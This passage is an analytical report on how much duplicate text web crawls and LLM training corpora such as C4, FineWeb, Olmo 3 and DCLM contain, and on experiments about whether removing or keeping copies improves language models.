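The newer crawl is the best check on the 29.2% because the researchers applied the same test to it. It consisted of 96 million pages drawn at random from a larger crawl by MSN Search in June 2004. Removing near-duplicates left 77 million pages, so about 20% were redundant.

The web probably did not lose a third of its redundancy in eighteen months. The MSN crawler considered page quality when choosing what to fetch, whereas PageTurner fetched pages in the order it found them. Random sampling also misses copies. If a text appears on two pages and each has a 50% chance of being sampled, both will be in the sample only 25% of the time. The 20% figure is therefore too low for the full MSN crawl, by an amount that depends on the crawl's size.

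Google's pages gave a result closer to the older ones. Before Henzinger received her 1.6 billion pages, a preliminary step had removed 25% to 30% as exact duplicates, though she did not know the precise figure. Near-duplicates would add less than two percentage points. She noted that the total depends on the crawler, especially on how it handles session IDs, the codes a site adds to its addresses to track visitors. A crawler that doesn't account for these codes will store the same page under a new address on every visit.

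| Crawl | Pages | What counted as a duplicate | Share with a copy | Redundant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltaVista, 1996 (Broder and colleagues) | 30 million | Similarity of at least 50%, ten-word shingles | 41% | 29% |
| PageTurner, 2002 (Fetterly and colleagues) | 150.8 million | Two of six supershingles | 38% | 29.2% |
| PageTurner, 2002 (Fetterly and colleagues) | 150.8 million | All six supershingles | 30.2% | 22.2% |
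| MSN Search, 2004 (Fetterly and colleagues) | 96 million | Two of six supershingles | not given | 20% |
| Google, by 2006 (Henzinger) | over 2 billion | Identical sequence of words | not given | 25–30% |

Large crawls in those years were roughly 20% to 30% redundant. Each figure describes a single crawl, so none of them includes the repeat visits to the same pages that are added when many snapshots are combined.

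All of them also count pages. PageTurner recorded the number of words on every page, so Fetterly and colleagues could have calculated a share of words too, but the 2003 paper doesn't report one. The two shares could differ widely. If redundant pages were half as long as the average page, 29.2% of the pages would contain only 14.6% of the text. If they were one and a half times as long, they would contain 43.8%. The largest clusters include blank pages and login forms, which suggests that redundant pages were short, but those clusters are too small a part of the total to establish that.

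### Searching for copied phrases

Afanasyev, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring redundancy level on the Web*, tried to measure duplication without a large crawl. They sampled more than 100,000 links from DMOZ, a human-edited web directory, and Delicious, a bookmarking site. For each page, they discarded sentences of fewer than ten words, picked a random passage of up to 32 words from the rest and searched for that exact phrase on Google, Yahoo and Bing. They took the number of results as the number of pages with the same content.

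About 40% of the phrases returned exactly one result, presumably the page they came from. On Google, 75% returned ten results or fewer, compared with 90% on Yahoo and Bing. Yahoo was using Bing's technology by then, so those two are not really independent sources. The paper calls this a surprisingly low level of duplication and concludes that copying is not yet a serious problem for most kinds of page.

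But the same numbers mean that about 60% of the pages had at least one apparent copy, far more than the 38% of 2002. It is even possible to estimate a redundant share from them. A page whose text appears on c pages accounts for 1/c of a distinct text, so

redundant share = 1 − average of 1/c

On Google, 40% of the phrases had one result, about 10% had two, 25% had three to ten and 25% had more. The redundant share is between 44% and 53%, depending on where the counts fall within those ranges. For Yahoo and Bing, it is between 37% and 43%.

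These figures are probably too high as estimates of duplicate pages. A 32-word phrase can match even when the rest of the page is different. For example, the researchers found one company's description of itself on its own site, in a directory of people and on two other sites. They also found that the search engines often counted a page twice, with and without "www" in its address, and sometimes ignored the quotation marks and searched for the separate words. Other errors lower the figures, because search engines hide some duplicates from their results, and links chosen by editors and bookmarkers should lead to fewer junk pages than a crawler would find.

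The sample is also a little unclear. According to the introduction, the researchers left out news and mailing lists because of their high duplication, yet News is one of the ten categories in the results. Of these categories, Recreation had the most copies and Culture the fewest. The study is decent evidence that many pages share a passage with a few others, but it can't replace a measurement of whole pages.

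### Later figures for the live web

Most of the later numbers come from Google employees. In a 2013 video, Matt Cutts, who led the company's work against web spam, said that "something like 25% or 30%" of the web's content was duplicate. Search Engine Journal's *Google On Percentage That Represents Duplicate Content* quotes him giving the example of people who copy a paragraph from a blog and link to it, so he may also have meant partial duplicates. Schwartz's *Google's Matt Cutts*, which reported the statement at the time, mentions no measurement behind it. The range matches the share of exact duplicates that Google had removed from Henzinger's pages at least seven years earlier, so Cutts may have been repeating an old internal figure.

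The press then rounded it up. Quartz's *between a quarter and a third of everything on the web* raised the upper end slightly, and Business Insider's *A Third Of The Internet Is Just A Copy Of Itself* put a third in the headline and 30 percent in the text. This rounding gave the public the same fraction as the research literature, but the agreement is not evidence that the fraction is right.

In November 2022 Gary Illyes, also of Google, showed a slide at an event in Singapore that read "60% of the internet is duplicate". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2022) reproduced the claim and raised the question of whether it referred to exact matches, near matches or pages on similar topics. The slide does not show that duplication had doubled since 2013, because Google knows of many addresses that lead to the same page, and a count that includes all of them could easily reach 60% even if far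 less of the text on distinct pages were copied. Neither of Google's numbers is much use for an estimate without a sample and a definition.

The most useful later measurement is from *CopyCat* (2021), which searched the research crawls ClueWeb09, ClueWeb12 and two Common Crawl snapshots for near-duplicates. These made up between 14% and 52% of the documents, depending on the crawl. The same project processed all four crawls, so most of the spread probably comes from how the crawlers chose their pages. The older figure of 29% falls within this range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any plausible estimate.

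Even a perfect count of exact duplicates in a recent snapshot would understate their share of the live web, because crawlers now try to avoid them. In *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries*, a mailing list discussion, Sebastian of Common Crawl explains that when several addresses return identical content, its software marks all but the simplest one as duplicates and waits longer before visiting them again.

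## How much duplication training corpora contain

Crawls of the live web were roughly 20% to 30% redundant when researchers measured them in the 1990s and 2000s. For training corpora, published duplicate shares range from almost nothing to 84%. Most of the high figures come from pooling many snapshots, and most of the low ones come from corpora whose makers had already removed duplicates.

### How repeat visits add up

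A website with 100 different pages that never change contains no duplicates, but a crawler that fetches the whole site every month for a year will store 1,200 pages with only 100 distinct texts. This makes 92% of the archive redundant.

El-Kishky, Chaudhary and colleagues (2019), in *CCAligned*, pooled 68 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2020 to look for pages that were translations of each other. They started with 169.4 billion documents and kept one for each address, which left 29.6 billion, or 83% fewer. The average address therefore appeared 5.7 times. (They ignored differences such as a leading "www", so some of the repeats were two forms of one address in the same snapshot.)

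A crawler can fetch the same address repeatedly only while that address exists. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) uses 15 half-yearly crawls of German university websites to estimate that about 27% of addresses turn over each year. If that rate is constant, the average address lasts a little over three years, and a monthly crawler could fetch it more than thirty times. Common Crawl fetches each address far fewer times on average because each snapshot covers only a sample of the web.

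New snapshots still overlap heavily with older ones. About two thirds of the pages in the August 2026 snapshot came from addresses that Common Crawl had fetched before. *Krutrim LLM* (Kumar, Kakde and colleagues, 2024), a report on a language model for Indian languages, gives the same proportion for a typical snapshot. Most addresses appear only once within a snapshot, so these pages become duplicates only when someone combines the snapshot with earlier ones and the text has stayed the same.

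*Olmo 3* gives the clearest measurement of how pooling snapshots increases the share of exact copies, because its developers removed copies in two steps. Searching within each snapshot removed 24% of the documents, and searching across all 104 snapshots removed another 43% of the original number, for a total of 67%. Both searches used the same pages, filters and definition of a copy, so the rise from 24% to 67% comes entirely from pooling. The 24% is close to the 22% of virtually identical pages in the 2002 crawl, but this may be a coincidence, since the Olmo pool contained only English pages that had passed a series of filters.

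The developers then used MinHash to find near-duplicates among the remaining 12.8 billion documents. This removed another 23% and left 9.8 billion, a total reduction of 75%. The true share of near-duplicates is probably higher than 23%, because the developers searched the documents in 32 separate parts and, as with the 100 parts of RefinedWeb, could not match copies in different parts. Most of the near-duplicates they did find must therefore have belonged to very large clusters.

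Other pooled corpora show similar reductions. Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, took Japanese pages from 21 snapshots between 2020 and 2023. Filtering left 646 million pages, and deduplication cut these to 186 million, a drop of 71%.

The highest share of duplicates, 84%, comes from *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which applied MinHash to FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, and reduced it from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion. FineWeb's makers had already deduplicated each snapshot but kept copies in different snapshots because removing them had made their models worse. Nearly all of the 84% is therefore presumably repetition between snapshots.

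Removing text shared between two snapshots can cut their combined size by at most half. The two in *FLUX*, from late 2025, had 312 billion and 290 billion tokens, so the cut would have been 48% if the larger had contained every text in the smaller. The measured reduction was 34%, which includes repetition within each snapshot.

Repeated crawling doesn't always bring back mostly old text. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compares two crawls of South Slavic websites made two years apart. Only about 20% of the texts in the older corpus had a near-duplicate in the newer one. The paper attributes this to rapid turnover, but a text will also be missing if the later crawl didn't reach its page. At the rate measured for German universities, 53% of addresses would survive for two years. If the later crawl reached 40% of those, it would find 21% of the old pages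 again, even without unusual turnover. The overlap between two crawls therefore depends on both how thoroughly each one covers the web and how quickly the web changes.

### The measurements side by side

In the table, the redundant shares for RedPajama and OSCAR are calculated from the cluster counts in *What's In My Big Data?*, and the Krutrim share covers eleven languages combined.

| Corpus | Source and year | Unit | Method | Scope | Share |
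|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | El-Kishky and colleagues, 2019 | Pages | One page per address | 68 snapshots | 83% redundant |
| C4 | Lee and colleagues, 2021 | Pages | MinHash and edit similarity | One snapshot, already cleaned | 3.04% with a copy |
| C4 | Lee and colleagues, 2021 | Tokens | Repeated passages of 50 tokens | One snapshot, already cleaned | 7.18% in such passages |
| RealNews | Lee and colleagues, 2021 | Pages | MinHash and edit similarity | News sites, already cleaned | 13.63% with a copy |
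| RealNews | Lee and colleagues, 2021 | Tokens | Repeated passages of 50 tokens | News sites, already cleaned | 19.4% in such passages |
| RedPajama | *What's In My Big Data?*, 2023 | Documents | Identical text | Finished corpus, web and other sources | 49% with a copy, 26% redundant |
| OSCAR (English) | *What's In My Big Data?*, 2023 | Documents | Identical text | Finished web corpus | 38% with a copy, 34% redundant |
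| Krutrim | Kumar and colleagues, 2024 | Probably pages | MinHash, threshold 0.7 | 93 snapshots, in batches | 48% redundant |
| Japanese web corpus | Okazaki and colleagues, 2024 | Pages | MinHash, threshold 0.9 | 21 snapshots | 71% redundant |
| Olmo 3 | *Olmo 3*, 2025 | Pages | Identical text | 104 snapshots, each on its own | 24% redundant |
| Olmo 3 | *Olmo 3*, 2025 | Pages | Identical text | 104 snapshots, pooled | 67% redundant |
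| Olmo 3 | *Olmo 3*, 2025 | Pages | Identical text, then MinHash | 104 snapshots, pooled | 75% redundant |
| FLUX | *FLUX*, 2026 | Tokens | Bloom filter | Two snapshots | 34% redundant |
| FineWeb-Edu | *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2026 | Tokens | MinHash | Whole corpus | 84% redundant |

### Why the shares differ

The ranking of two corpora can depend on whether one measures the share of documents that have an identical copy or the share that would be removed by keeping one of each. In RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA model, 459.5 million of 930.5 million documents have an identical copy, which is the source of the common statement that half of RedPajama is duplicate text. But *What's In My Big Data?* also reports that these documents form 218.9 million clusters, or about two documents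 per cluster, so keeping one of each would remove only 26% of the corpus. OSCAR has a smaller share of documents with a copy, but its clusters average eight documents, and keeping one of each would remove 34%. Its most common text, a notice telling visitors to register before logging in, occurs 1.79 million times.

Counting tokens instead of pages makes little difference when most copies are repeat visits. Deduplication removed 71% of the Japanese pages and also 71% of the characters. That makes sense, since pages fetched several times can be of any length. The two counts are more likely to diverge in a corpus whose makers have already removed the repeat visits, because what remains includes more boilerplate and template pages. In C4, 3.04% of documents had a near-duplicate, but 7.18% of tokens were in a repeated passage, often on a page that was otherwise original. (Lee and colleagues also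 give 7.18% as the share of tokens removed. It would have to be lower if they had kept one occurrence of each passage.)

Earlier cleaning probably explains more of the spread than anything except pooling. Penedo and colleagues ran the deduplication they had built for RefinedWeb on four existing corpora. It removed 7.6% of C4, 10.8% of the 2021 release of OSCAR, 60.8% of the 2022 release and 45.3% of The Pile. Both OSCAR releases come from the same archive. The main difference is that the project removed repeated lines, about 55% of the text, from the 2021 release but not from the 2022 release. The Pile's figure has a different explanation, since the corpus includes some sources, such as Wikipedia, up to three times by design.

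A large corpus can look almost free of duplicates because they were removed before it was measured. The English part of mC4, a successor to C4, draws on 71 months of crawls and has 3.9 billion documents, of which only 48,255 have an identical copy. Its makers had already removed repeated spans of three sentences, as was done for C4. Measuring only the finished corpus would therefore understate how common exact duplicates are on the web.

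Part of a corpus may already have been deduplicated before its duplicates are counted. When Li and colleagues kept one article per web address, their English collection lost almost three quarters of its articles, but their collection in other languages shrank only from 39 million to 37 million. Common Crawl seems unlikely to revisit only English news. FineWeb is an English corpus, so the articles in other languages must come from a different collection, probably one that its makers had already deduplicated across snapshots.

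The figures for C4 and RealNews describe the duplication left after such cleaning and are far too low to use for raw web text. But even a small amount of remaining duplication can affect a model. Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. They had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt and counted the tokens that belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. After one complete pass over the data, copied passages made up 1.9% of the output of the model trained on the original C4, compared with 0.19% for the model trained without near-duplicate documents and 0.14% for the one trained without repeated passages. After two passes, deduplication reduced the share of copied text by a factor of between six and nine.

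Removing duplicates that made up a few percent of the corpus reduced copying from the training data about tenfold. Some texts in C4 occurred tens of thousands of times, and a model is much more likely to memorize those than a text it has seen once. When Lee and colleagues prompted the model trained on the original corpus with the beginning of a duplicated text, it reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. The harm duplicates do therefore depends heavily on how often individual texts recur, and the share of duplicates in a corpus is a poor guide to it.

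Estimates of duplication also depend on the detection method. *DataComp-LM* (2024) calls duplicates "poorly defined", and *LSHBloom* (2024) compares several methods on the same test documents. The paragraph matching used for Dolma, an open corpus, found fewer than 40% of the duplicates. Two methods based on short word sequences found the most, but with more false matches. In OSCAR, counting only identical documents gives a redundant share of 34%, whereas Penedo and colleagues used MinHash and a search for repeated passages to remove 60.8% of what appears to be the same release.

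Compared with all this, the similarity threshold seems to matter less. The Japanese corpus had a stricter threshold than Krutrim, 0.9 against 0.7, and still lost a larger share. In part this is because the nominal threshold is misleading. With the 40 bands of 20 values that Okazaki and colleagues describe, the standard formula gives a pair with a similarity of 0.82 an even chance of a match. (They put the chance at 92.5% for a similarity of 0.9. The formula gives 99.4%, and 92.5% would be right for 20 bands.)

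The more important difference is that Kumar and colleagues never compared all their pages with each other. They worked in batches of about 10 million documents, each covering one to two years of snapshots, to avoid losing too much data. Deduplication removed only 36% of the Hindi material and 45% of the Bengali, but about two thirds for Malayalam, Marathi, Kannada, Gujarati and Punjabi. Hindi and Bengali were the two largest collections and needed several batches, so copies in different batches survived. Each of the five smaller languages would have fitted into a single batch. Telugu and Odia, at about 55%, don't fit the pattern as well. (The report labels these figures as millions of tokens in one place and describes them as documents in another. Only documents make sense, because 85 million tokens of Hindi from 93 snapshots would be absurdly little.)

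For a given set of duplicate clusters, the choice of which copy to keep doesn't change the number of pages left, but it can make old snapshots seem to contribute little. Okazaki and colleagues kept the newest copy of each page, and under 20% of the pages from around 2020 survived. Much of the text from the removed pages is still in the corpus, in copies from later snapshots. If they had kept the oldest copy, the 2020 pages would have survived and the recent snapshots would have looked redundant. The choice can also change the number of tokens. El-Kishky and colleagues kept the longest version of each page, so their corpus contains more text than it would if they had kept the newest.

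Finally, the measured share of duplicates depends on whether filtering comes before or after deduplication. Suppose a crawl of 100 pages contains 40 copies of one cookie notice and two copies each of 30 articles. Deduplicating the whole crawl leaves 31 texts, so 69% of the pages are redundant. If a quality filter removes the notices first, deduplication reduces the remaining 60 pages to 30, so 50% are redundant. Both orders end with the same 30 articles, because a filter that looks only at the text treats exact duplicates alike. With near-duplicates, the filter may keep one version and reject another, so the order can change which texts remain.

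The 75% reported in *Olmo 3* is a share of the documents left after filtering. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents and discarded about 85% of them before looking for copies. The 29 billion duplicates they then removed were only 11% of the original crawl. Neither percentage measures the redundancy of the raw crawl, because nobody counted the copies among the filtered-out pages. Duplication also varies with the kind of document. In the same report, MinHash removed just 2.3% of 160 million academic PDFs from the developers' own crawl, which already contained each file only once.

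### When the address is the same but the text is new

Counting repeated addresses is much easier than comparing texts, and it identifies duplicates correctly when a page has not changed between visits. Penedo and colleagues found that Common Crawl often returned to such pages. But a newspaper's front page keeps the same address while its text changes every day. A corpus with one page per address discards all but one of these front pages, although most of the discarded text may appear nowhere else under that address.

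The text at a web address can change between crawls. Kumar and colleagues noted that a page fetched again within about a year is likely to be largely unchanged, but that this may not hold over longer periods. They used batches of one to two years partly to preserve older versions that might be unique. El-Kishky and colleagues chose the longest version of a page because pages gain and lose text between visits. They also had people check 180 pairs of supposed translations on the live web. In 40% of the cases that looked like mismatches, the page had changed since the crawl or the address now led somewhere else.

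Their 83% therefore includes some text that was not redundant. It also excludes copies of the same text at different addresses, such as agency reports and mirrors, so the archive's actual redundancy could be higher or lower. As a rough comparison, CCAligned had 5.7 documents per address, while the *Olmo 3* pool had 3.0 documents per distinct text, or 3.9 after the search for near-duplicates. Changes to revisited pages probably account for part of the gap, but the Olmo pool was also filtered, limited to English and drawn from more snapshots.

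### Questions to ask of a quoted share

A single percentage can't be used in an estimate until several questions have answers:

- Does it count addresses, pages or tokens?
- Is it the share with a copy or the redundant share?
- Did the texts have to be identical, and if not, how similar?
- How many snapshots did the search cover, and did it compare all of them with each other?
- What had the makers of the corpus already removed?
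- What is the total that the percentage refers to?

The abstract of the Krutrim report puts redundancy at 70% of crawled web pages. The report's only basis for this figure is that Common Crawl had already fetched two thirds of a snapshot's addresses. Nobody compared the texts, and the earlier copies are in other snapshots. The figure is a reasonable first guess at how little a new snapshot adds to an archive, but subtracting 70% from a single snapshot would remove far too much. The 24% from *Olmo 3* is a better starting point for estimating the number of distinct texts within one snapshot.

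## Choosing which copies to remove

Removing every duplicate can make a training corpus worse. Pages that appear several times tend to be better than pages that appear once, so deduplication changes the mix of text as well as its amount. The FineWeb team found this effect while building the corpus, which is why FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens but far fewer when duplicates are excluded.

### FineWeb's experiments

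Penedo and colleagues extracted the English text from 96 snapshots and dropped adult sites and obviously poor pages, which left about 36 trillion tokens. They then deduplicated all the snapshots together with MinHash, starting with the newest, from December 2023, and working back to the oldest. This removed 89% of the tokens, leaving 4 trillion.

Models with 1.71 billion parameters, trained on a random 350 billion of those tokens, did little better on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on text with all its duplicates. They did far worse than models trained on RefinedWeb.

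To find out why, the team looked at a snapshot from late 2013. Global deduplication had kept 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on that and another on the 31 billion. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. (The paper puts the kept share at 10%, but 31 billion out of 491 billion is about 6%.)

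The order of processing probably explains much of this. As in the Japanese corpus, deduplication kept only the newest copy of each page. Good articles often stay online for years, so the pages left from 2013 were mostly those that had disappeared, changed completely or never resembled anything else. The experiment therefore shows that text without later copies was worse than text with them, but not that a second copy is useful, since newer snapshots still supplied the removed articles.

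The team next deduplicated each snapshot separately, with the same settings. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on a sample of them matched models trained on RefinedWeb. Four lighter ways of removing repeats from the 20 trillion tokens all produced worse models. One of them kept a single page per web address, which left 5.6 trillion tokens, and the other three deleted repeated lines, which left between 2.9 and 4.4 trillion.

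Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing copies from clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents. Removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 documents, roughly the number of snapshots, may do harm. A page that Common Crawl fetched in fifty snapshots can have fifty copies in FineWeb, so a random sample of FineWeb will contain far more copies of such pages than a random sample of the globally deduplicated text.

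They also suspected that a filter aimed directly at poor text would work better than relying on copies. They used the leftover 2013 pages as examples of bad text and looked for measurable differences from the separately deduplicated version of the same snapshot. One difference was that few lines on the bad pages ended with punctuation. Three filters based on such differences removed about 22% of tokens in a test on a 2019 snapshot and raised the average score by about 1%.

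### Why small training runs hide the harm

FineWeb's tests used 350 billion tokens out of 20 trillion. A sample that small contains few of the copies in the full corpus, so it can't reveal much of the harm they do. Penedo and colleagues illustrated this by simulating 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each, an extreme case in which every document occurs 100 times in the full 20 trillion.

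If a sample contains a fraction f of the corpus, the probability that a document in the sample has no other copy in it is (1 − f)^99. The table applies this formula to samples of different sizes.

| Tokens sampled | Fraction of the corpus | Sampled documents with no copy in the sample | Average copies of each distinct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.005% | 99.5% | 1.0 |
| 28 billion | 0.14% | 87% | 1.1 |
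| 100 billion | 0.5% | 61% | 1.3 |
| 350 billion | 1.75% | 17% | 2.1 |
| 1 trillion | 5% | 0.6% | 5.0 |
| 20 trillion | 100% | 0% | 100 |

If every snapshot contained the same texts, a model trained on 350 billion tokens would see each text about twice, whereas one trained on everything would see it 100 times. Real snapshots overlap less, so FineWeb's samples must have contained even fewer repeats. The experiments mostly measured how copies change the mix of pages, and they provide little evidence of how much training on the same page many times harms a model.

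Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found a way to measure that drawback in a small run. They sampled from DCLM-baseline, the 3.8 trillion tokens of filtered web text published with *DataComp-LM*. They kept or discarded whole clusters of near-duplicates, so that their sample repeated each text about as often as the full corpus did. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens chosen in four ways.

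| How the training text was chosen | Average score on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Whole clusters, with all their copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| One page per cluster, then a random sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| A random sample of all pages | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One page from each cluster of at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |

The model trained on all the copies did no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The random sample, which favours pages with many copies but rarely includes the same page twice, beat plain deduplication. Choosing only pages with many copies still gave a competitive model, even though it discarded over 96% of the documents. A large number of copies is therefore a sign of good text, but training on all of them harms the model.

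### Fifteen trillion tokens, three or four trillion distinct

FineWeb had 15 trillion tokens after the last quality filters. Educating Silicon, a blog that has estimated how much text exists in the world, calculates that full deduplication would remove about 75% of them and leave 3 to 4 trillion. This fits the experiments, in which global deduplication left 4 trillion tokens before those filters. The filters removed a quarter of the separately deduplicated text, and the same reduction would bring the 4 trillion down to 3 trillion.

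Other well-known corpora contain a similar proportion of repeats. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, give estimates for three of them.

| Corpus | Published tokens | Distinct tokens | Redundant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 3–4 trillion | 73–80% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 85% |
| FineWeb-Edu, looser version | 5.4 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 80% |
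| DCLM-baseline | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 74% |

A page needs an educational score of 3 to be included in the smaller version of FineWeb-Edu and 2 for the larger, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). The 84% redundancy mentioned earlier was measured on a dataset that started at 6.28 trillion tokens, which must have been close to the larger version. A different tokenizer could explain part of the difference in size between that dataset and the larger version.

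Three teams globally deduplicated nearly the same archive and got similar totals. Penedo and colleagues had 4 trillion tokens left from 96 snapshots, and Su and colleagues had 4.4 trillion from 99. The web portion of the corpus behind *K2-V2*, also from 99 snapshots, has about 3.5 trillion words, or 4.4 trillion tokens at 0.8 words per token. The teams filtered their text differently, so the close agreement is partly luck. But about 4 trillion tokens is a reasonable estimate of the distinct English text in Common Crawl as of mid-2024 that passes ordinary quality filters.

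Training once on all of FineWeb is equivalent to making four or five passes over its distinct text. The repetition is uneven because pages that stayed online for years appear many times and others only once.

### Setting the number of copies by quality

Filtering for quality makes a corpus more repetitive. DCLM-baseline consists of the top 10% of a larger pool, ranked by a program trained to recognise good text. Fang and colleagues found a higher proportion of duplicates in it than in the pool. The proportion of near-duplicates also rose with size, from 33% in a version built from a small part of the crawl to 83% in one built from 20 times as many crawl files.

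They then tried choosing the number of copies directly. They ranked each document by the program's quality score and by how many copies it originally had, and used the worse of the two rankings. With 3.8 trillion tokens to choose from and only 138 billion needed, the best strategy was to take one copy of each of the highest-ranked documents. This scored 46.1 on the 22 tasks and 46.0 on MMLU, compared with 41.7 and 28.5 for plain deduplication. Allowing up to four copies of the best documents was slightly worse.

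The result changed when distinct text was scarce. Fang and colleagues cut the corpus to 280 billion tokens but kept whole clusters of duplicates, so many of those tokens were still repetition. To train on 138 billion tokens from this corpus, a model had to read each distinct document about three times, and it scored 40.4. Giving the best documents up to five copies and weaker ones fewer raised the score to 41.2. The gain is small, but it suggests that another copy of a good page can help more than the first copy of a bad one.

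Several teams now remove all the copies they can find and then put some back. *K2-V2* repeats a page three times if it had 2 to 5 copies and more often if it had more, up to ten times for pages with more than 1,000 copies. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a corpus in over 1,000 languages, argues instead that the most copied pages should be repeated less because they are usually of lower quality.

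Its developers compared how often their quality filters rejected pages from clusters of different sizes. In French and most other languages they checked, the filters rejected pages with no copies or very many copies more often than those in between. The developers included pages ten times if they came from the cluster size with the lowest rejection rate, once if they came from sizes with above-average rates, and an intermediate number of times otherwise. This generally improved their models. *Fine PT-PT Web* gives larger clusters more weight but caps it for very large ones, which its makers treat as a sign of spam or boilerplate.

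A single count of copies does not distinguish pages that have stayed online for years from texts that many sites have reprinted. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) counts snapshots and domains separately and uses the two counts as quality signals, among many others.

### Removing repeated passages by frequency and length

Whole-page deduplication leaves repeated passages inside pages that are otherwise different. A team at Tencent measured how common these passages are in FineWeb-Edu after near-duplicate pages had been removed, in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. When they split the text into lines, 54.2% of it occurred only once, 21.8% two to four times and 11.1% more than 20 times. The most frequent passages were mostly menus, copyright notices and other boilerplate. The rarer repeats included ordinary paragraphs, quotations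 and text from successive versions of a page. Among passages repeated about equally often, longer ones were more likely to be templates or wholesale copies.

The team therefore wanted to keep more copies of passages that were short or seldom repeated. Their formula imitates something that happens by accident when developers search a corpus in separate parts. Suppose a passage has C copies scattered at random over N parts, and a program deletes it from any part where it occurs more than once. A copy survives if none of the other C − 1 copies is in the same part, which has probability (1 − 1/N)^(C−1). The expected number of survivors is

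g(C) = C × (1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

The method counts passages across the whole corpus, so N is only a setting for how strictly to delete. A second term lowers the number for long passages. With L as the length in characters, the number of copies to keep is

1 + (g(C) − 1) × max(0, 1 − L/512), rounded up

The team set N to 33.3. With this setting, the program keeps all four copies of a 100-character passage that occurs four times, 11 copies if it occurs 33 times, and one if it occurs 200 times. It always keeps one copy of a passage of 512 characters or more. To avoid leaving many small gaps in pages, the program deletes a stretch of text only if it is at least 100 characters long.

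The team trained 30-billion-parameter models on 295 billion tokens from each version of the corpus and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks.

| Treatment of FineWeb-Edu | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| MinHash on whole pages | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each repeated passage | 0.80 trillion | 52.14 |
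| MinHash, then a suffix array | 0.94 trillion | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then the frequency and length rule | 0.91 trillion | 52.90 |

Applying the rule without MinHash scored 52.92, about 0.1 points above the suffix array, but that difference is too small to mean much. The comparison with keeping one copy is more informative because both methods find the same repeated passages and differ only in how many copies they delete. Keeping one copy removed more text and scored about 0.8 points lower.

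On 562 billion tokens from web pages containing code, the rule removed 11% of the text and raised the average score on five benchmarks from 37.98 to 41.40. In this test, the researchers compared the rule only with no deduplication, so a simpler method might have done as well. The main experiment is also limited because the models trained on the original FineWeb-Edu used less than 5% of it, too small a sample for its duplicate pages to do much harm.

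### The case for removing every copy

There are still strong arguments for global deduplication. It reduces memorization, and Lee and colleagues measured a tenfold drop in C4. *K2-V2* adds that it reduces overlap with test data. If copies of the pages that developers set aside to test a model remain in the training data, the test partly measures recall. The same applies to benchmark questions that many sites have reposted, although ordinary deduplication leaves one copy of each in the training data.

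Its makers consider control over repetition the most important benefit. When each text occurs only once, developers can decide which texts to repeat and how often, instead of accepting however many copies the crawler collected.

The advantage of keeping copies may also shrink when a model is trained on the corpus for several passes. Fang and colleagues trained 12-billion-parameter models on random and deduplicated samples of DCLM-baseline. After one pass, the random sample scored 55.0 on the 22 tasks and the deduplicated sample scored 53.3. With a tenth as much text and ten passes, the deduplicated sample scored slightly higher, at 49.5 compared with 49.0. This evidence is weak because the random sample still scored higher on MMLU, at 52.9 compared with 51.4.

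The results for a small specialised corpus are clearer. *Primus* (2025) selected 1.21 billion tokens about cybersecurity from FineWeb, of which 0.23 billion remained after deduplication. *Primus* then continued training one copy of an existing model on the deduplicated text and another on a random 0.23 billion tokens from the original selection. The copy trained on deduplicated text did significantly better on cybersecurity questions. The random sample was about a fifth of the original selection, so it contained many of the repeats, unlike the samples of under 2% in FineWeb's experiments.

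Finally, global deduplication gives a more accurate count of the available text. In *Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, G and Kezendirane (2026) combined public web datasets for a Tamil language model, and these datasets mostly came from the same few crawls. They estimated that about 45 billion tokens of native Tamil were available after removing only exact matches. Removing near-duplicates across all the datasets reduced this to 16 to 19 billion.

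Boilerplate shared by many news sites had linked unrelated articles through chains of matches into a cluster of 259,644 documents. In large clusters, Kumaresan and colleagues therefore removed a document only if it directly matched a better one.

Further cleaning left 13.9 billion tokens, but they planned to train on about 29 billion tokens of Tamil, so they repeated the web text about 2.2 times and the best sources up to four times. By the earlier estimate, a single pass over part of the data would have been enough.

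## How much a repeated token adds

A count of distinct tokens understates how much training a text can support, because a model can train on the same text more than once. The second pass is worth almost as much as new text, but the hundredth adds little and can do harm. Converting a data stock into an effective stock therefore requires a value for each pass after the first.

### The 2023 formula

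The usual starting point is a formula from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of C4 for up to 1,500 epochs. (An epoch is one complete pass over the training data.) For each model they measured the loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. They then looked for the amount of fresh text that would have given the same loss:

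effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

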